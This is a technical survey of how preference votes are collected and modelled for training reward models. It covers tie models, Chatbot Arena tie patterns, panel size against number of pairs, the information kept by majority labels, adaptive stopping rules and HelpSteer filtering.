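A better reason to use a tie model is that some annotators declare ties more readily than others. Suppose two groups judge similar pairs with a true gap of 1. One group has no tie option, and the other follows the Davidson model with δ = 2. Training with ties labelled 0.5 gives a gap of 1 for the first group and 0.5 for the second, although both have the same preferences. A Davidson model with a separate δ for each group gives 1 for both, but only if the model describes the annotators well. If everyone uses the tie option in much the same way, or the developer only needs to know which response is better, a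 0.5 label is simpler and loses little.

### What people mean by a tie in chatbot arenas

In both models, ties become rarer as the reward gap widens. Tang and colleagues looked for this pattern in 106,000 Chatbot Arena votes on 55 language models, using the difference between two language models' ratings as the gap. The tie rate hardly changed across most of the range. Ties were rarer only in the top tenth of rating differences, by 4% to 11%.

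Ties depended more on how easy or objective the question was. Ignoring ties when updating the ratings improved predictions even of ties, but leaving out the same number of votes at random did not. The threshold idea can still apply to reward models, because they score individual responses rather than chatbots.

A single threshold for every comparison fits arena votes badly. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found that the standard Rao–Kupper and Davidson models had errors above 10% on ties. Letting the threshold vary between pairs of chatbots reduced the errors by two orders of magnitude, although a model with more parameters will nearly always fit the data it was fitted to better. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead makes the threshold depend on the prompt, which would allow for more ties on easy questions.

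Chatbot Arena also has a separate button for "Tie (both bad)". Frick and colleagues model this answer by adding an imaginary bad chatbot with a score of zero. Under this model, two chatbots that also score zero get "both bad" a third of the time, while two that score 2 get it 6% of the time. These votes therefore contain information about absolute quality, which Bradley–Terry scores lack.

Ties between two bad videos can mislead a reward model that treats all ties alike. This happened in *SoliReward* when the training data included 150,000 such pairs.

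A tie can also mean that two responses have different strengths. *EditReward* (2025), a study of image editing, identifies tied pairs in which each image is better on a different quality, and replaces each pair with two training examples, one with each image as the winner. Under Bradley–Terry, this has the same effect as one example with a 0.5 label and double weight. The paper reports smoother training and steadier improvement on validation data.

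### Why a 2–2 split is different from a declared tie

All these models describe one judge who compares two responses and may find no winner. But a 2–2 split can come from four people who each saw an obvious winner. A developer who records that split as a tie is modelling disagreement between people as one person's limited ability to perceive a difference.

Suppose 60% of people always choose A and 40% always choose B. Nobody would declare a tie, and the correct reward gap is 0.41. A developer collects votes on many similar pairs, labels each pair with the majority's choice, or as a tie if the panel splits evenly, and fits the Rao–Kupper model to those labels.

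| Training data | Pairs labelled as ties | Fitted threshold | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panels of two | 48% | 1.12 | 0.54 |
| Panels of four | 35% | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Panels of six | 28% | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Every vote separately | 0% | 0 | 0.41 |

The threshold is meant to measure the smallest difference a judge can detect, but here it depends on panel size. With panels of four, the model predicts that a judge would declare a tie on 38% of equally good pairs, when the true figure is zero. The model also overestimates the reward gap, as happens with other labels based on majorities.

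The error can spread to other pairs if all pairs share one threshold. With a threshold of 0.81, a pair with individual votes of 80% for A, 20% for B and no ties gets a gap of about 2.0 instead of 1.39.

A likelihood for the whole panel avoids these problems. If a members choose A, b choose B and t declare a tie, the probability of the result is

n! / (a! b! t!) × P(A)^a × P(B)^b × P(tie)^t

where n = a + b + t. Ameli and colleagues use the same formula to count wins, losses and ties between two chatbots. For a panel, it treats a 2–2 split as four decisive votes and four declared ties as four ties. If annotators have no tie option, the developer can set the threshold to zero, which gives ordinary per-vote training.

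A shared threshold still limits what the model can learn from one pair. In the Rao–Kupper model, P(tie) is proportional to P(A) × P(B), so a declared tie has the same effect on the gap as one vote for each response. Two declared ties therefore affect the gap exactly as a 2–2 split does, and differ from it only in their effect on the threshold. To record that difference, the reward model would need to predict a threshold for each pair as well as a reward. A 2–2 split would lower the predicted threshold, and declared ties would raise it.

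Even a threshold of zero describes two firm camps poorly, since it implies that each person might choose either response. A fuller model would give each camp its own gap. Suppose the threshold is log 3, and half the population has a gap of 4 in favour of A while the other half has a gap of 4 in favour of B. A panel of four with a tie option then splits 2–2 without any declared ties 31% of the time, compared with 2% if everyone has a gap of zero. A panel with one vote for each response and two declared ties is 32 times as likely if everyone has a gap of zero as it is with the two camps. Without a tie option, as in AlpacaFarm, panels from either population would split 2–2 on 37.5% of pairs.

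## Three, five or seven annotators, or more comparisons

A larger panel gives a more precise measure of preferences on each pair, but money spent on extra votes for one pair can't be spent on new pairs. A budget of 15,000 votes could cover 15,000 pairs with one vote each, 5,000 with three, 3,000 with five or about 2,140 with seven.

Developers vary widely in how they make this choice, and Coyne notes that they often don't explain why. One vote per pair seems to be common. The experiments in *ResponseRank* (2025) used one randomly chosen vote of the four on each MultiPref pair, to imitate typical data collection. For training a reward model, the evidence mostly supports single votes. Repeat votes are more useful when new pairs are expensive or scarce, or when the aim is to measure how divided people are about particular pairs.

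### How single votes teach strength

One vote can't show whether 55% or 95% of people would agree with it. But a reward model fits many pairs at once, so it can learn how strong a preference is from votes that different people cast on different pairs.

Votes can show the size of a reward gap only because people sometimes choose the less popular response. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates annotators with the Bradley–Terry formula, but multiplies the reward gap by a factor β that sets how reliable they are. The simulated annotators make more mistakes when the gap is small, so their error rate reveals its size. If β were infinite, every vote would go to the better response, and the votes would show only the order of the responses.

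Collecting votes on new pairs can also give a more precise average than collecting repeat votes on the same pairs. Suppose an average of 60% of people prefer A across a family of similar pairs, but the share varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. A thousand pairs with one vote each estimate the average with a standard error of 1.55 points. With two hundred pairs and five votes each, the standard error is 1.82 points, because whatever is unusual about a pair affects all five of its votes.

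Random labelling errors distort the estimated strength of a preference well before they reverse the ranking, so averaging over many labels can still recover which response is preferred. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) tested this by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in some training pairs. Accuracy hardly fell until 30–40% of the labels were swapped, but the models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50%. The Bradley–Terry model predicts both effects. Swapping 30% of labels reduces an 80% share for one response to 62%, which shrinks the best-fitting score gap from 1.39 to 0.49 without changing its sign.

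Noise still reduces accuracy, which fell from 84.3% to 75.7% on RewardBench when Afsharrad and colleagues made half of their training labels random. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a simulation with 300,000 labels, each drawn once from the Bradley–Terry model, so that 33.6% differed from the noiseless label. The scaling trend under study held, though the fit was slightly looser. The researchers suspect that noisy labels require more comparisons before the errors average out.

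### When new pairs cannot replace repeat votes

Averaging votes across pairs is reliable only when there are enough similar pairs. Suppose a dataset has only 25 prompts of some unusual kind, and 60% of people prefer the more cautious response to each. The chance that the cautious responses get fewer than half of all votes is 15% with one vote per pair and about 1% with five. A developer who can't find more prompts of this kind can add evidence only by asking more people about the existing pairs.

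A large network may also memorize individual pairs instead of averaging over them. If a pair's only vote went to the less popular response, the network can then learn that this response is much better. Memorizing the vote share from a 3–2 split does less harm because the target is only 0.6. According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), reward models tend to memorize erroneous patterns, and complex or ambiguous prompts attract more disagreement. Single votes are therefore least reliable on these prompts, so averaging matters most there.

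Adding votes, whether through larger panels or more comparisons, does not help if the whole pool makes the same mistake. It also helps little if the network can't distinguish pairs with a 95% share from pairs with a 55% share. The network will learn something in between for both, even if the developer can see from large panels that they differ.

When repeat votes help, the first few help most. Under the uniform prior on p, the first vote on a pair reduces the expected log loss in predicting the next annotator's vote by 0.057. The second vote reduces it by a further 0.031, the third by 0.019, the fourth by 0.013 and the fifth by 0.010.

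Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, measured the same effect on labels for the emotions expressed in dialogue. They set aside one annotator's label and predicted it from the others' labels on the same item. On the IEMOCAP dataset, the first additional label reduced the loss by 0.583 and the second by 0.221. On each of two other datasets, the first also reduced the loss about three times as much as the second. These amounts don't carry over to preferences, because the task has several possible emotions instead of two responses. A reward model that has learned from similar pairs would also gain less from the first vote, because it could already partly predict that vote.

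### How much a majority label keeps

The comparison changes if a developer buys several votes and then keeps only the majority label. Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine an unknown number, here the reward gap. With many votes, the smallest possible standard error is about 1 divided by the square root of the total information.

The information in a label depends on how quickly its probability changes as the gap changes, and on how random the label is:

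information = (change in the label's probability per unit of gap)² / variance of the label

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance p of a vote for A changes by p(1 − p) per unit of gap, and the variance of the vote is also p(1 − p). The information in one vote is therefore p(1 − p), and n independent votes contain n times as much. At p = 60%, a thousand independent votes contain 240 units of information, so the standard error of the estimated gap is 1/√240, or about 0.065.

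Three votes on an evenly divided pair contain 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 units of information. The chance that A wins the majority changes by 0.375 per unit of gap, compared with 0.25 for a single vote. The variance of the majority label is 0.25, so the label contains 0.375²/0.25 = 0.5625 units, or 75% of the information in the three votes.

For any odd panel, if Q is the probability that the majority chooses A and Q′ is its slope with respect to p, the fraction kept is

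Q′² × p(1 − p) / (n × Q(1 − Q))

| Population share preferring A | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 70% | 68% |
| 60% | 73% | 66% | 62% |
| 70% | 66% | 54% | 46% |
| 80% | 53% | 35% | 23% |
| 90% | 32% | 13% | 5% |

Majority labels lose the most information on lopsided pairs because the labels for those pairs hardly ever vary. When 90% of people prefer A, a panel of five chooses A 99.1% of the time. It would choose A nearly as often if the share were 85%, so the label barely distinguishes the two shares. The majority label from those five votes contains only 63% as much information about the gap as one person's vote. At an 80% share, the majority of seven is slightly less informative than the majority of five, even though it uses two more votes.

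Spending the 15,000 votes on panels of five and keeping only the majority labels would therefore be equivalent to about 10,500 single votes if annotators were evenly divided on every pair, and to about 1,900 if they were divided 90 to 10. These figures assume that the developer knows the panel size and allows for it when fitting the gap, since the estimated gap will otherwise be too wide. Keeping the full vote counts loses no information. If all the pairs have the same gap, 3,000 pairs with five recorded votes each determine it as precisely as 15,000 pairs with one.

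The formula also shows that votes are most informative on evenly divided pairs, where each vote provides 0.25 units of information, compared with only 0.09 on a pair with a 90% share. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) tested a related idea with direct preference optimization in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, using the language model's implied rewards to select response pairs for labelling. Pairs with small reward gaps generally gave better results than random pairs or pairs with large gaps. This is consistent with the formula, although a small predicted gap doesn't guarantee that people are evenly divided.

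### When a new pair costs more than a vote

A fixed number of votes is the right budget for comparing larger panels with more pairs only if new pairs are free. Each new pair needs a prompt and two responses, and producing them adds to the cost.

Suppose a developer wants to estimate an average share, such as how often people prefer a new model's responses to an old model's. This is two-stage sampling, since the developer first samples pairs and then samples annotators for each one. With N pairs and n votes per pair, the variance of the estimate is

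B/N + W/(N × n)

where B is the variance of p between pairs and W is the variance of votes within a pair, the average of p(1 − p). More pairs reduce both terms, but more votes per pair reduce only the second. If each pair costs c to create and each vote costs v, the total cost is N(c + nv). Minimizing the variance for a given total cost gives

best n = √((c/v) × (W/B))

Larger panels are more useful when pairs are expensive or when people disagree a lot about each one. If W is four times B, a panel of three is best when a pair costs 2.25 times as much as a vote, a panel of five when it costs 6.25 times as much, and a panel of seven when it costs 12.25 times as much. A single vote is best if a pair costs less than half as much as a vote.

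If the average share is close to 50%, the rate at which two annotators agree gives B, and W is 0.25 minus B.

| Two annotators agree | W/B | Cost ratio for n = 3 | For n = 5 | For n = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 2.25 | 6.25 | 12.25 |
| 67% | 2 | 4.5 | 12.5 | 24.5 |
| 72% | 1.27 | 7.1 | 19.6 | 38.5 |

At the 72% agreement that Stiennon and colleagues reported for summaries, a pair would have to cost about seven times as much as a vote before panels of three became the best choice. The ratio is usually far lower for chatbot responses. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) points out that generating more responses is cheap compared with paying people to judge them. Annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which built a large preference dataset, spent between 10 seconds and 5 minutes on each pair.

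If a pair costs 2 cents to generate and a vote costs 50 cents, the rule gives one vote per pair at every agreement rate in the table. But if an expert charges $20 to write a difficult prompt and each vote costs $2, the best panel size at 60% agreement is about six.

The differences can be modest. At 60% agreement and with free pairs, 15,000 votes give the following standard errors:

| Votes per pair | Pairs | Standard error of the average share |
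|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,000 | 0.41 points |
| 3 | 5,000 | 0.48 points |
| 5 | 3,000 | 0.55 points |
| 7 | 2,140 | 0.61 points |

The rule minimizes the error of one average, but a reward model has to learn a different gap for each kind of pair. New prompts can also help the model with subjects the old prompts didn't cover, and the rule leaves out this benefit. The rule requires every pair to have the same number of votes, although a developer could vary the panel size between pairs. It also needs an estimate of B, which can't be obtained from data with only one vote per pair.

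A more serious omission is that each annotator usually judges many pairs. Suppose annotators differ in how much they favour the new model, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With a pool of 16, the size AlpacaFarm used, these differences alone give a standard error of 5/√16, or 1.25 points. That is three times the sampling error of 15,000 single votes and stays the same however many pairs those 16 people judge. Hiring more people would reduce it, even with only one vote per pair.

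### Tests of training on a fixed budget

Researchers studied this choice for other kinds of labels before reward models became common. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data*, showed that a developer can estimate how reliable each worker is even when every example has only one label. Their method trains a classifier on the raw labels, then compares each worker's labels with the classifier's predictions. A worker who answers at random will disagree with the classifier more often than a careful worker will. The method then retrains the classifier with less weight on unreliable workers' labels.

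Khetan and colleagues proved that labelling many examples once is better than labelling fewer examples repeatedly if worker quality is above a threshold. Image experiments, some with simulated workers and some with real ones, supported this when unlabelled examples cost almost nothing. But their method assumes every example has a correct answer. In preference data, an annotator who often disagrees with the model may have different tastes, and giving that person's votes less weight would move the model towards the majority.

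*Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021) compared 12,000 examples labelled once with 4,000 examples labelled by a majority vote of three annotators. The single labels gave better results for all three models on all four language tasks. The table shows average scores for two of the tasks, recognizing offensive language and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

| Training data | Labels bought | Offensive language | Sentence pairs |
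|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 examples, one label each | 12,000 | 81.5 | 58.7 |
| 4,000 examples, majority of three | 12,000 | 80.4 | 56.9 |
| 10,000 examples, with 1,000 suspicious ones labelled twice more | 12,000 | 81.6 | 59.1 |
| 12,000 examples, gold labels | More than 12,000 | 82.0 | 59.6 |

The gold labels in the last row raised the scores by less than a point, so cleaner labels could add little. Having a third as many examples lowered the scores by more than that, even with cleaner labels. Relabelling only the examples that the model fitted worst did about as well as single labels or slightly better.

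Labelling more examples isn't always better than collecting more labels for each one. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) cites a 2008 study by Sheng and colleagues in which some decision-tree models learned more from many labels per example when the labels were very noisy.

Repeat labels also do better when the model has to predict how annotators will split. In *Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation*, Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021) replaced 5,000 single-label examples with 500 that had ten labels each. They used two sets of sentence pairs on which people often disagree, and measured the mismatch (KL divergence) between the predicted and actual shares of labels.

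| Test set | Mismatch, single labels only | Mismatch, with ten-label examples | Accuracy, single labels only | Accuracy, with ten-label examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosSNLI | 0.548 | 0.211 | 71.0% | 74.8% |
| ChaosMNLI | 0.799 | 0.180 | 60.4% | 69.1% |

Training on single labels made the models overconfident, and a few hundred examples with several labels corrected much of this. However, the experiment probably overstates the benefit of repeat labels. The ten-label examples came from the same collection as the test examples, while the single-label ones came from older datasets. The models also trained on the ten-label examples last, which gave them more influence.

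### Newer evidence from reward models

No study described here compares 15,000 single preference votes with 5,000 panels of three, but two sets of results are relevant. In Nie and colleagues' experiment on character chatbots, reward models trained on one random vote per pair did about as well as those trained on all three. The single-vote models used only a third as many votes, so the experiment did not compare equal budgets. It suggests that the extra two votes per pair added little for predicting winners, and that the developer could have collected votes on new pairs instead.

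In the same project, Nie and colleagues collected preferences in batches over several months. A reward model trained on data up to November 2024 correctly predicted 61.9% of the choices in the December batch of ordinary chats. Adding that batch to the training data raised accuracy on it to 74.2%, but raised accuracy on the September batch by only about one percentage point. Collecting more votes on the September pairs is unlikely to have taught the model what was different about the December pairs.

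But a larger dataset is not always better. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a small starting set brought almost no improvement. Performance rose steadily when the added pairs were carefully selected and checked, and 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The uncurated pairs may have had poor labels or repeated what the model had already learned. Either way, the advantage of collecting single votes on more pairs depends on the new pairs being about as good as the old ones.

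### Comparing two models

Dorner and Hardt studied how to build a test set that shows which of two classifiers is more accurate. The correct answer for each example is the one most of the population would give. The tester buys a fixed number of votes, labels each example with the majority of m votes and picks the classifier that matches more of these labels. Dorner and Hardt proved that one vote per example (m = 1) gives the best chance of picking the better classifier if the budget is large enough.

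The reason is easiest to see with three votes. If each annotator is right with probability q, errors in the labels reduce the expected difference between the classifiers' scores to 2q − 1 times the true difference. Taking the majority of three increases the measured difference by a factor of

1 + 2q(1 − q)

which is never more than 1.5. Spending the same votes on three times as many examples reduces the random error by a factor of √3, or 1.73, so the extra examples are always worth more. This argument compares only bounds on the error. The full proof uses Cramér's theorem, a result about how quickly the probability of a rare outcome falls as a sample grows.

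The theorem applies to reward models, because choosing the better of two responses is a yes-or-no classification. Suppose one reward model agrees with the population's majority on 75% of pairs and another on 70%, their mistakes are independent, and each annotator agrees with the majority 70% of the time. The table shows the chance of identifying the better model with 1,500 votes, counting a draw as half a correct identification.

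| Votes per test pair | Test pairs | Chance of identifying the better model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 89% |
| 3 | 500 | 84% |
| 5 | 300 | 82% |
| 7 | 214 | 81% |

Dorner and Hardt conjecture that single labels are best for any budget, and they found no exception in a search of nearly five billion combinations of settings. They note that repeat labels could be better when examples are expensive, as in the two-stage rule, or when the tester needs a model's exact accuracy and not just its rank, since noisy labels make every model look worse than it is.

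The theorem can also fail if the worse model shares the annotators' mistakes. Suppose hurried annotators often choose the longer response, and one reward model does the same. Single votes could then favour that model no matter how many pairs the test includes. Panels would help only if most annotators still chose the better response on the affected pairs.

Nie and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They call evaluation with several annotators essential because their single-vote test showed almost no improvement from training. But they did not test three times as many single-vote pairs. At q = 0.7, a true improvement of 4 points appears as 1.6 points on single votes, which a small test set could easily miss but a larger one would detect. Also, their other test set contained only unanimous pairs, which are easier and may have shown a larger improvement for that reason.

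### Measuring opinion on contested items

Studies of reproducible evaluation often recommend far more than seven annotators. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated human ratings of offensive and toxic text and two AI models, one whose ratings followed the human distribution exactly and one with added errors. They tested how the number of items and the number of ratings per item affected the chance of detecting the difference between the two models.

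The better choice between more items and more ratings per item depended on how the models were scored. Mean absolute error is the average distance between a model's mean rating for an item and the human mean. With this score, fewer items and more ratings worked better, in some cases as many as 100 ratings per item. With 1,000 items, a significant result required at least 25 raters. But when the score counted how many items each model won, more items were better.

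*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) summarizes *Forest vs Tree*, a related study by some of the same researchers. In five datasets with categorical labels, adding ratings per item improved the reliability of evaluations more than adding items did. 1,000 ratings or fewer could be enough if each item had more than ten ratings.

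These earlier studies treated the ratings of different items as independent, even though the same person usually rates many of them. Pandita and colleagues instead tracked raters across items. One of their datasets, DICES, contains 350 conversations with an AI system, and the same 123 people rated the safety of every one. When the researchers sampled raters, they used the same people for all the sampled conversations, so a strict rater affected every item. In another dataset, people had rated the toxicity of social media comments in batches of 20.

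The table shows the best number of ratings per item at the smallest total budget that gave a significant result. The Jensen–Shannon distance measures how far apart two distributions of answers are.

| Dataset and score | Raters drawn separately for each item | Raters tracked across items |
|---|---|---|
| DICES, mean absolute error | 40 (1,000 ratings in all) | 100 (1,000) |
| DICES, Jensen–Shannon distance | 40 (1,000) | 100 (1,000) |
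| DICES, accuracy | 40 (5,000) | 40 (5,000) |
| Toxicity, mean absolute error | 9 (500) | 20 (1,000) |
| Toxicity, accuracy | 1 (500) | 1 (2,500) |

The rise from 40 to 100 shows that a few raters can't represent a population, however many items they rate. The exact numbers are less certain, because above ten ratings per item the researchers tested only in steps of 20, up to 100. With a smaller difference between the models, the best number for the mean absolute error on DICES rose from 80 to 100 instead. A thousand ratings at 100 per item cover only ten conversations, which would be a narrow test of a chatbot.

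### Why the recommendations differ

For two of these purposes, errors in individual votes can cancel out. A reward model averages over similar pairs, and a test of which model is more accurate adds up results from the whole test set. But a score such as the mean absolute error compares each prediction with the votes on one item before averaging, so noise in those votes becomes part of the score.

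Suppose 60% of people prefer A on every pair. One reward model correctly predicts 60%, and another predicts 100%. With one vote per pair, the first model's mean absolute error is 0.48, because it is 0.4 away from the vote 60% of the time and 0.6 away the rest of the time. The overconfident model's error is only 0.40. More pairs would make this wrong ranking more certain. With 100 votes per pair, the correct model's error falls to about 0.04, while the overconfident model's stays at about 0.40.

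The squared error doesn't have this problem. With single votes, it averages 0.24 for the correct model and 0.40 for the overconfident one. A developer can therefore check a reward model's calibration with single votes on many pairs, using a score such as the Brier score or log loss. Large panels are necessary only for estimating the share on particular pairs, and three, five or seven votes are too few for that. Estimating a share to within 10 points takes about 92 votes per pair, so 15,000 votes would cover only about 160 pairs.

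Another part of the difference comes from the simulated models in the reproducibility studies. They gave as many answers to each item as the human raters did, so reducing the number of ratings per item made the models noisier too. This may be why even accuracy favoured 40 ratings per item on DICES. Dorner and Hardt's classifiers, by contrast, always give the same answer to the same example.

A developer can use different panel sizes within one budget. Dorner and Hardt recommend first collecting several labels per item on a small sample, to find out how ambiguous the task is, and single labels after that. With 15,000 votes, a developer could have two people judge each of 600 pairs and one person judge each of another 13,800. If the two annotators agreed on 72% of the 600 pairs, the standard error of that rate would be 1.8 points, which is precise enough to estimate W/B and decide whether larger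 panels would be worth the extra votes.

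## Adding annotators only when the first ones disagree

With a fixed panel, an obvious pair gets as many votes as a close one. A developer can save money by starting with a few annotators and adding more only where they disagree. The majority labels stay the same, but the panel size depends on the votes, which changes what a recorded split means.

### Three votes, then two more

Suppose a developer asks three people about each pair and adds two more if the first three are not unanimous. This always gives the same winner as five votes, because two later votes cannot overturn a 3–0 lead and every other pair gets all five. The first three annotators disagree on a fraction 3p(1 − p) of pairs, so the average number of votes is

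3 + 6p(1 − p)

This comes to 4.3 votes when p = 0.7, 3.5 when p = 0.9 and 4.5 when the population is evenly divided.

Stopping as soon as the majority is settled saves more votes. If a fourth vote turns 2–1 into 3–1, the fifth cannot change the result. Only pairs that reach 2–2 need a fifth vote, and at p = 0.7 the average falls to 3.9 votes per pair. *EMS* (2026) applies this rule to panels of AI agents, stopping when the remaining agents can no longer change the winner. With human annotators, the extra saving requires waiting for the fourth vote before requesting the fifth.

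### What a recorded 3–0 hides

The table shows the votes a dataset would contain if 70% of people preferred A on every pair.

| Votes for A and B | Five votes on every pair | Three votes, then two more if divided |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 16.8% | never |
| 3–0 | never | 34.3% |
| 4–1 | 36.0% | 21.6% |
| 3–2 | 30.9% | 27.8% |
| 2–3 | 13.2% | 11.9% |
| 1–4 | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| 0–3 | never | 2.7% |
| 0–5 | 0.2% | never |

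If voting had continued after a 3–0 for A, 42% of those pairs would have ended 4–1 and 9% 3–2. Because the rule leaves out these later dissenting votes but always counts early ones, the recorded vote shares average 0.73 instead of 0.70. A reward model trained on these shares, with equal weight for each pair, would learn a gap of 1.01 instead of 0.85.

The distortion is larger for estimates of agreement. Two random people agree on 58% of these pairs, but averaging the agreement within each recorded panel gives 67%. A developer who relied on the 67% figure would think preferences across the dataset were much stronger than they are.

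The stopping rule does not weaken the evidence about which response most people prefer. If a share p of people prefer A, three votes for A have probability p³ whether or not the developer planned to stop there. Under the uniform prior, a 3–0 vote therefore still gives a 94% chance that most people prefer A.

### Correcting the shares

Per-vote training removes the bias when pairs have the same p. If a annotators chose A and b chose B, the likelihood is proportional to p^a(1 − p)^b under any rule that uses only the recorded votes to decide whether to continue. The rule changes only the number of voting orders that can produce the result. A 4–1 vote can occur in five orders with a fixed panel of five, but in only three under the three-then-two rule, because the dissenter must be among the first three annotators. This changes a constant in the likelihood from 5 to 3, which does not affect the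 best-fitting gap.

At p = 0.7, the average pair then contributes 2.98 votes for A out of 4.26, or exactly 70%. Soft labels give the same result if the developer multiplies each pair's loss by its number of votes.

A smaller problem remains if the network cannot distinguish close pairs from lopsided ones. If p is 0.9 on half the pairs and 0.5 on the other half, the average is 0.70, but close pairs get more votes, which lowers the pooled share to 0.68. A developer who wants every pair to count equally can set each pair's target to the expected share among its first three votes, given the final count. The targets are then 1 for a 3–0 vote, 0.67 for 4–1 and 0.56 for 3–2, and their expected value is p for every pair.

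Users need the stopping rule to calculate those targets, so the developer should publish it with the data. They also need to know whether the release omits any votes and whether the extra annotators came from the same pool as the first ones. If the first three were crowdworkers and the last two were experts, the votes do not share one p and the simple likelihood is wrong. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) recommends publishing the raw annotations as well as the final labels. Recording the order of the votes would let users recover the first three directly.

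### Stopping at a lead or a confidence level

*Theoretical Foundations of δ-margin Majority Voting* (Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis, 2021) describes another approach, which is to keep adding annotators until one response leads by a set margin. With a margin of two, voting can stop at 2–0, 3–1 or 4–2, but never at 3–2. If every annotator has a 70% chance of being right, this rule picks the right response 84.5% of the time with an average of 3.4 votes, compared with 83.7% for a fixed panel of five.

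When pairs differ in difficulty, the same margin is less convincing if it took more votes to reach. Under the uniform prior, the winner of a 2–0 vote has an 88% chance of being the more popular response, compared with 77% for the winner of a 4–2 vote. Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis report that practitioners on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, made a similar complaint about treating 7–2 like 6–1. *How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014) makes the required lead grow with the square root of the number of votes, the same rate at which leads grow by chance. An optional second term lowers the required lead again as votes accumulate, so voting on an evenly divided item eventually ends.

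Kumar, Sandler and Varshavskaya (2024), in *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget*, estimate each labeler's accuracy from examples with known answers, then use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the leading label is correct. They stop collecting labels when this probability passes a threshold, or after five labels.

In simulations with 15,000 labels and labelers who were 80–100% accurate, the method labelled about 50% more examples than a majority of five and had an error rate of 0.83%, compared with 0.86%. Kumar and colleagues report an average of 2.75 labels per example, although 15,000 labels over their 4,517 examples would be 3.3 each. With labelers who were 60–90% accurate, the method needed 4.07 labels per example, so it saved fewer labels.

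Suppose all labelers are 90% accurate and each item gets at most five labels. If voting stops once confidence in the majority answer reaches 95%, it ends at 2–0 or 3–1, and a 3–2 vote occurs only because of the five-label limit. With a 99% threshold, the possible final votes are 3–0, 4–1 and 3–2. Most recorded votes would therefore look decisive.

The confidence score is also a poor soft label for preferences, because it is the probability that the label is right, not the share of people who prefer the response. When two such labelers agree, the confidence is 98.8%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 4.4. Kumar and colleagues simulated their labelers and assumed one correct answer per image. On a preference pair where people really do split 60–40, their method would count the minority's votes as errors.

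### Which splits survive in HelpSteer2

In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues added annotators to a sample when the first three gave helpfulness scores that differed by more than 2 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Samples had 3.41 annotators on average. If every enlarged panel had five members, about a fifth of the samples received two extra annotators.

This rule adds annotators when the first three give scores that are far apart, whether or not they prefer the same response. Suppose two annotators give A a 3 and B a 2, while the third gives A a 2 and B a 3. They split 2–1, but the panel stays at three because their scores are so close. If all three prefer A but one scores both responses 3 points lower than the others do, the panel grows to five.

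Wang and colleagues then kept the three annotations that agreed most closely and removed samples on which those three still differed by more than 2 points. Their vendor also removed annotations from people who consistently disagreed with others. In all, filtering excluded about half of the annotations and raised agreement on helpfulness, measured by weighted kappa, from 0.465 to 0.791.

This process can preserve a 2–1 split if the scores are close, but it may hide a 3–2 split in which the scores are further apart. If three people give A a 4 and B a 1, and two do the reverse, the three annotations that agree best all favour A, so preferences derived from the filtered scores would look unanimous.

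### What HelpSteer3-Preference changed

HelpSteer3-Preference uses specialists as well as general annotators. Wang and colleagues required relevant degrees for science questions, software engineering experience for code and fluency for tasks in other languages. When an annotator answered "neither response is valid", HelpSteer2-Preference excluded only that annotation, but HelpSteer3-Preference removes the whole pair. If each annotator had a 5% chance of giving that answer, this rule would remove 14% of pairs with three annotators and 23% of pairs with five.

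Both datasets use the average of the three most similar preference scores. The table shows the result when every annotator finds one response only slightly better.

| Full panel | Scores kept | Overall score | Used to train the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 3–0 | Slightly better | Yes |
| 2–1 | 2–1 | 0 | No |
| 4–0 or 3–1 | 3–0 | Slightly better | Yes |
| 2–2 | 2–1 | 0 | No |
| 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2 | 3–0 | Slightly better | Yes |

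Adding two annotators to a 2–1 panel turns a pair that training would have excluded into one that looks unanimous. If 70% of people slightly prefer A, the labels left by panels of three favour A 92.7% of the time, which produces a learned gap of 2.54. With panels of five, the labels favour A 83.7% of the time, and the learned gap is 1.64. The correct gap is 0.85 in both cases.

Users of the public version cannot undo this, because it contains at most three individual preferences per pair. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3* page also describes a score of 0 as "about the same", although annotators could not give that answer and the individual scores behind a 0 always split 2–1.

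NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3* loads the first response in these pairs as both the chosen and the rejected one. The reward gap is then always zero, so each pair adds 0.69 to the training loss but the model learns nothing from it. A label of 0.5 on the two actual responses would have pulled their rewards together.

### Routing pairs between people and AI

Disagreement or uncertainty can also determine whether a person sees a pair at all. In *Hybrid Preferences* (2025), Miranda and colleagues send selected comparisons to human annotators and use AI labels for the rest. Later systems differ mainly in how they select the comparisons that people label.

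In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) use a language model to label every pair, then train a reward model on those labels. They then look for pairs that the reward model ranks differently from the training label. People check many of these, and the procedure automatically flips the labels that conflict most strongly with the reward model's ranking. After several rounds on HH-RLHF and the Reddit summaries, the labels were about as accurate as those in a fully human-labelled dataset, with only 6–7% of the human annotations.

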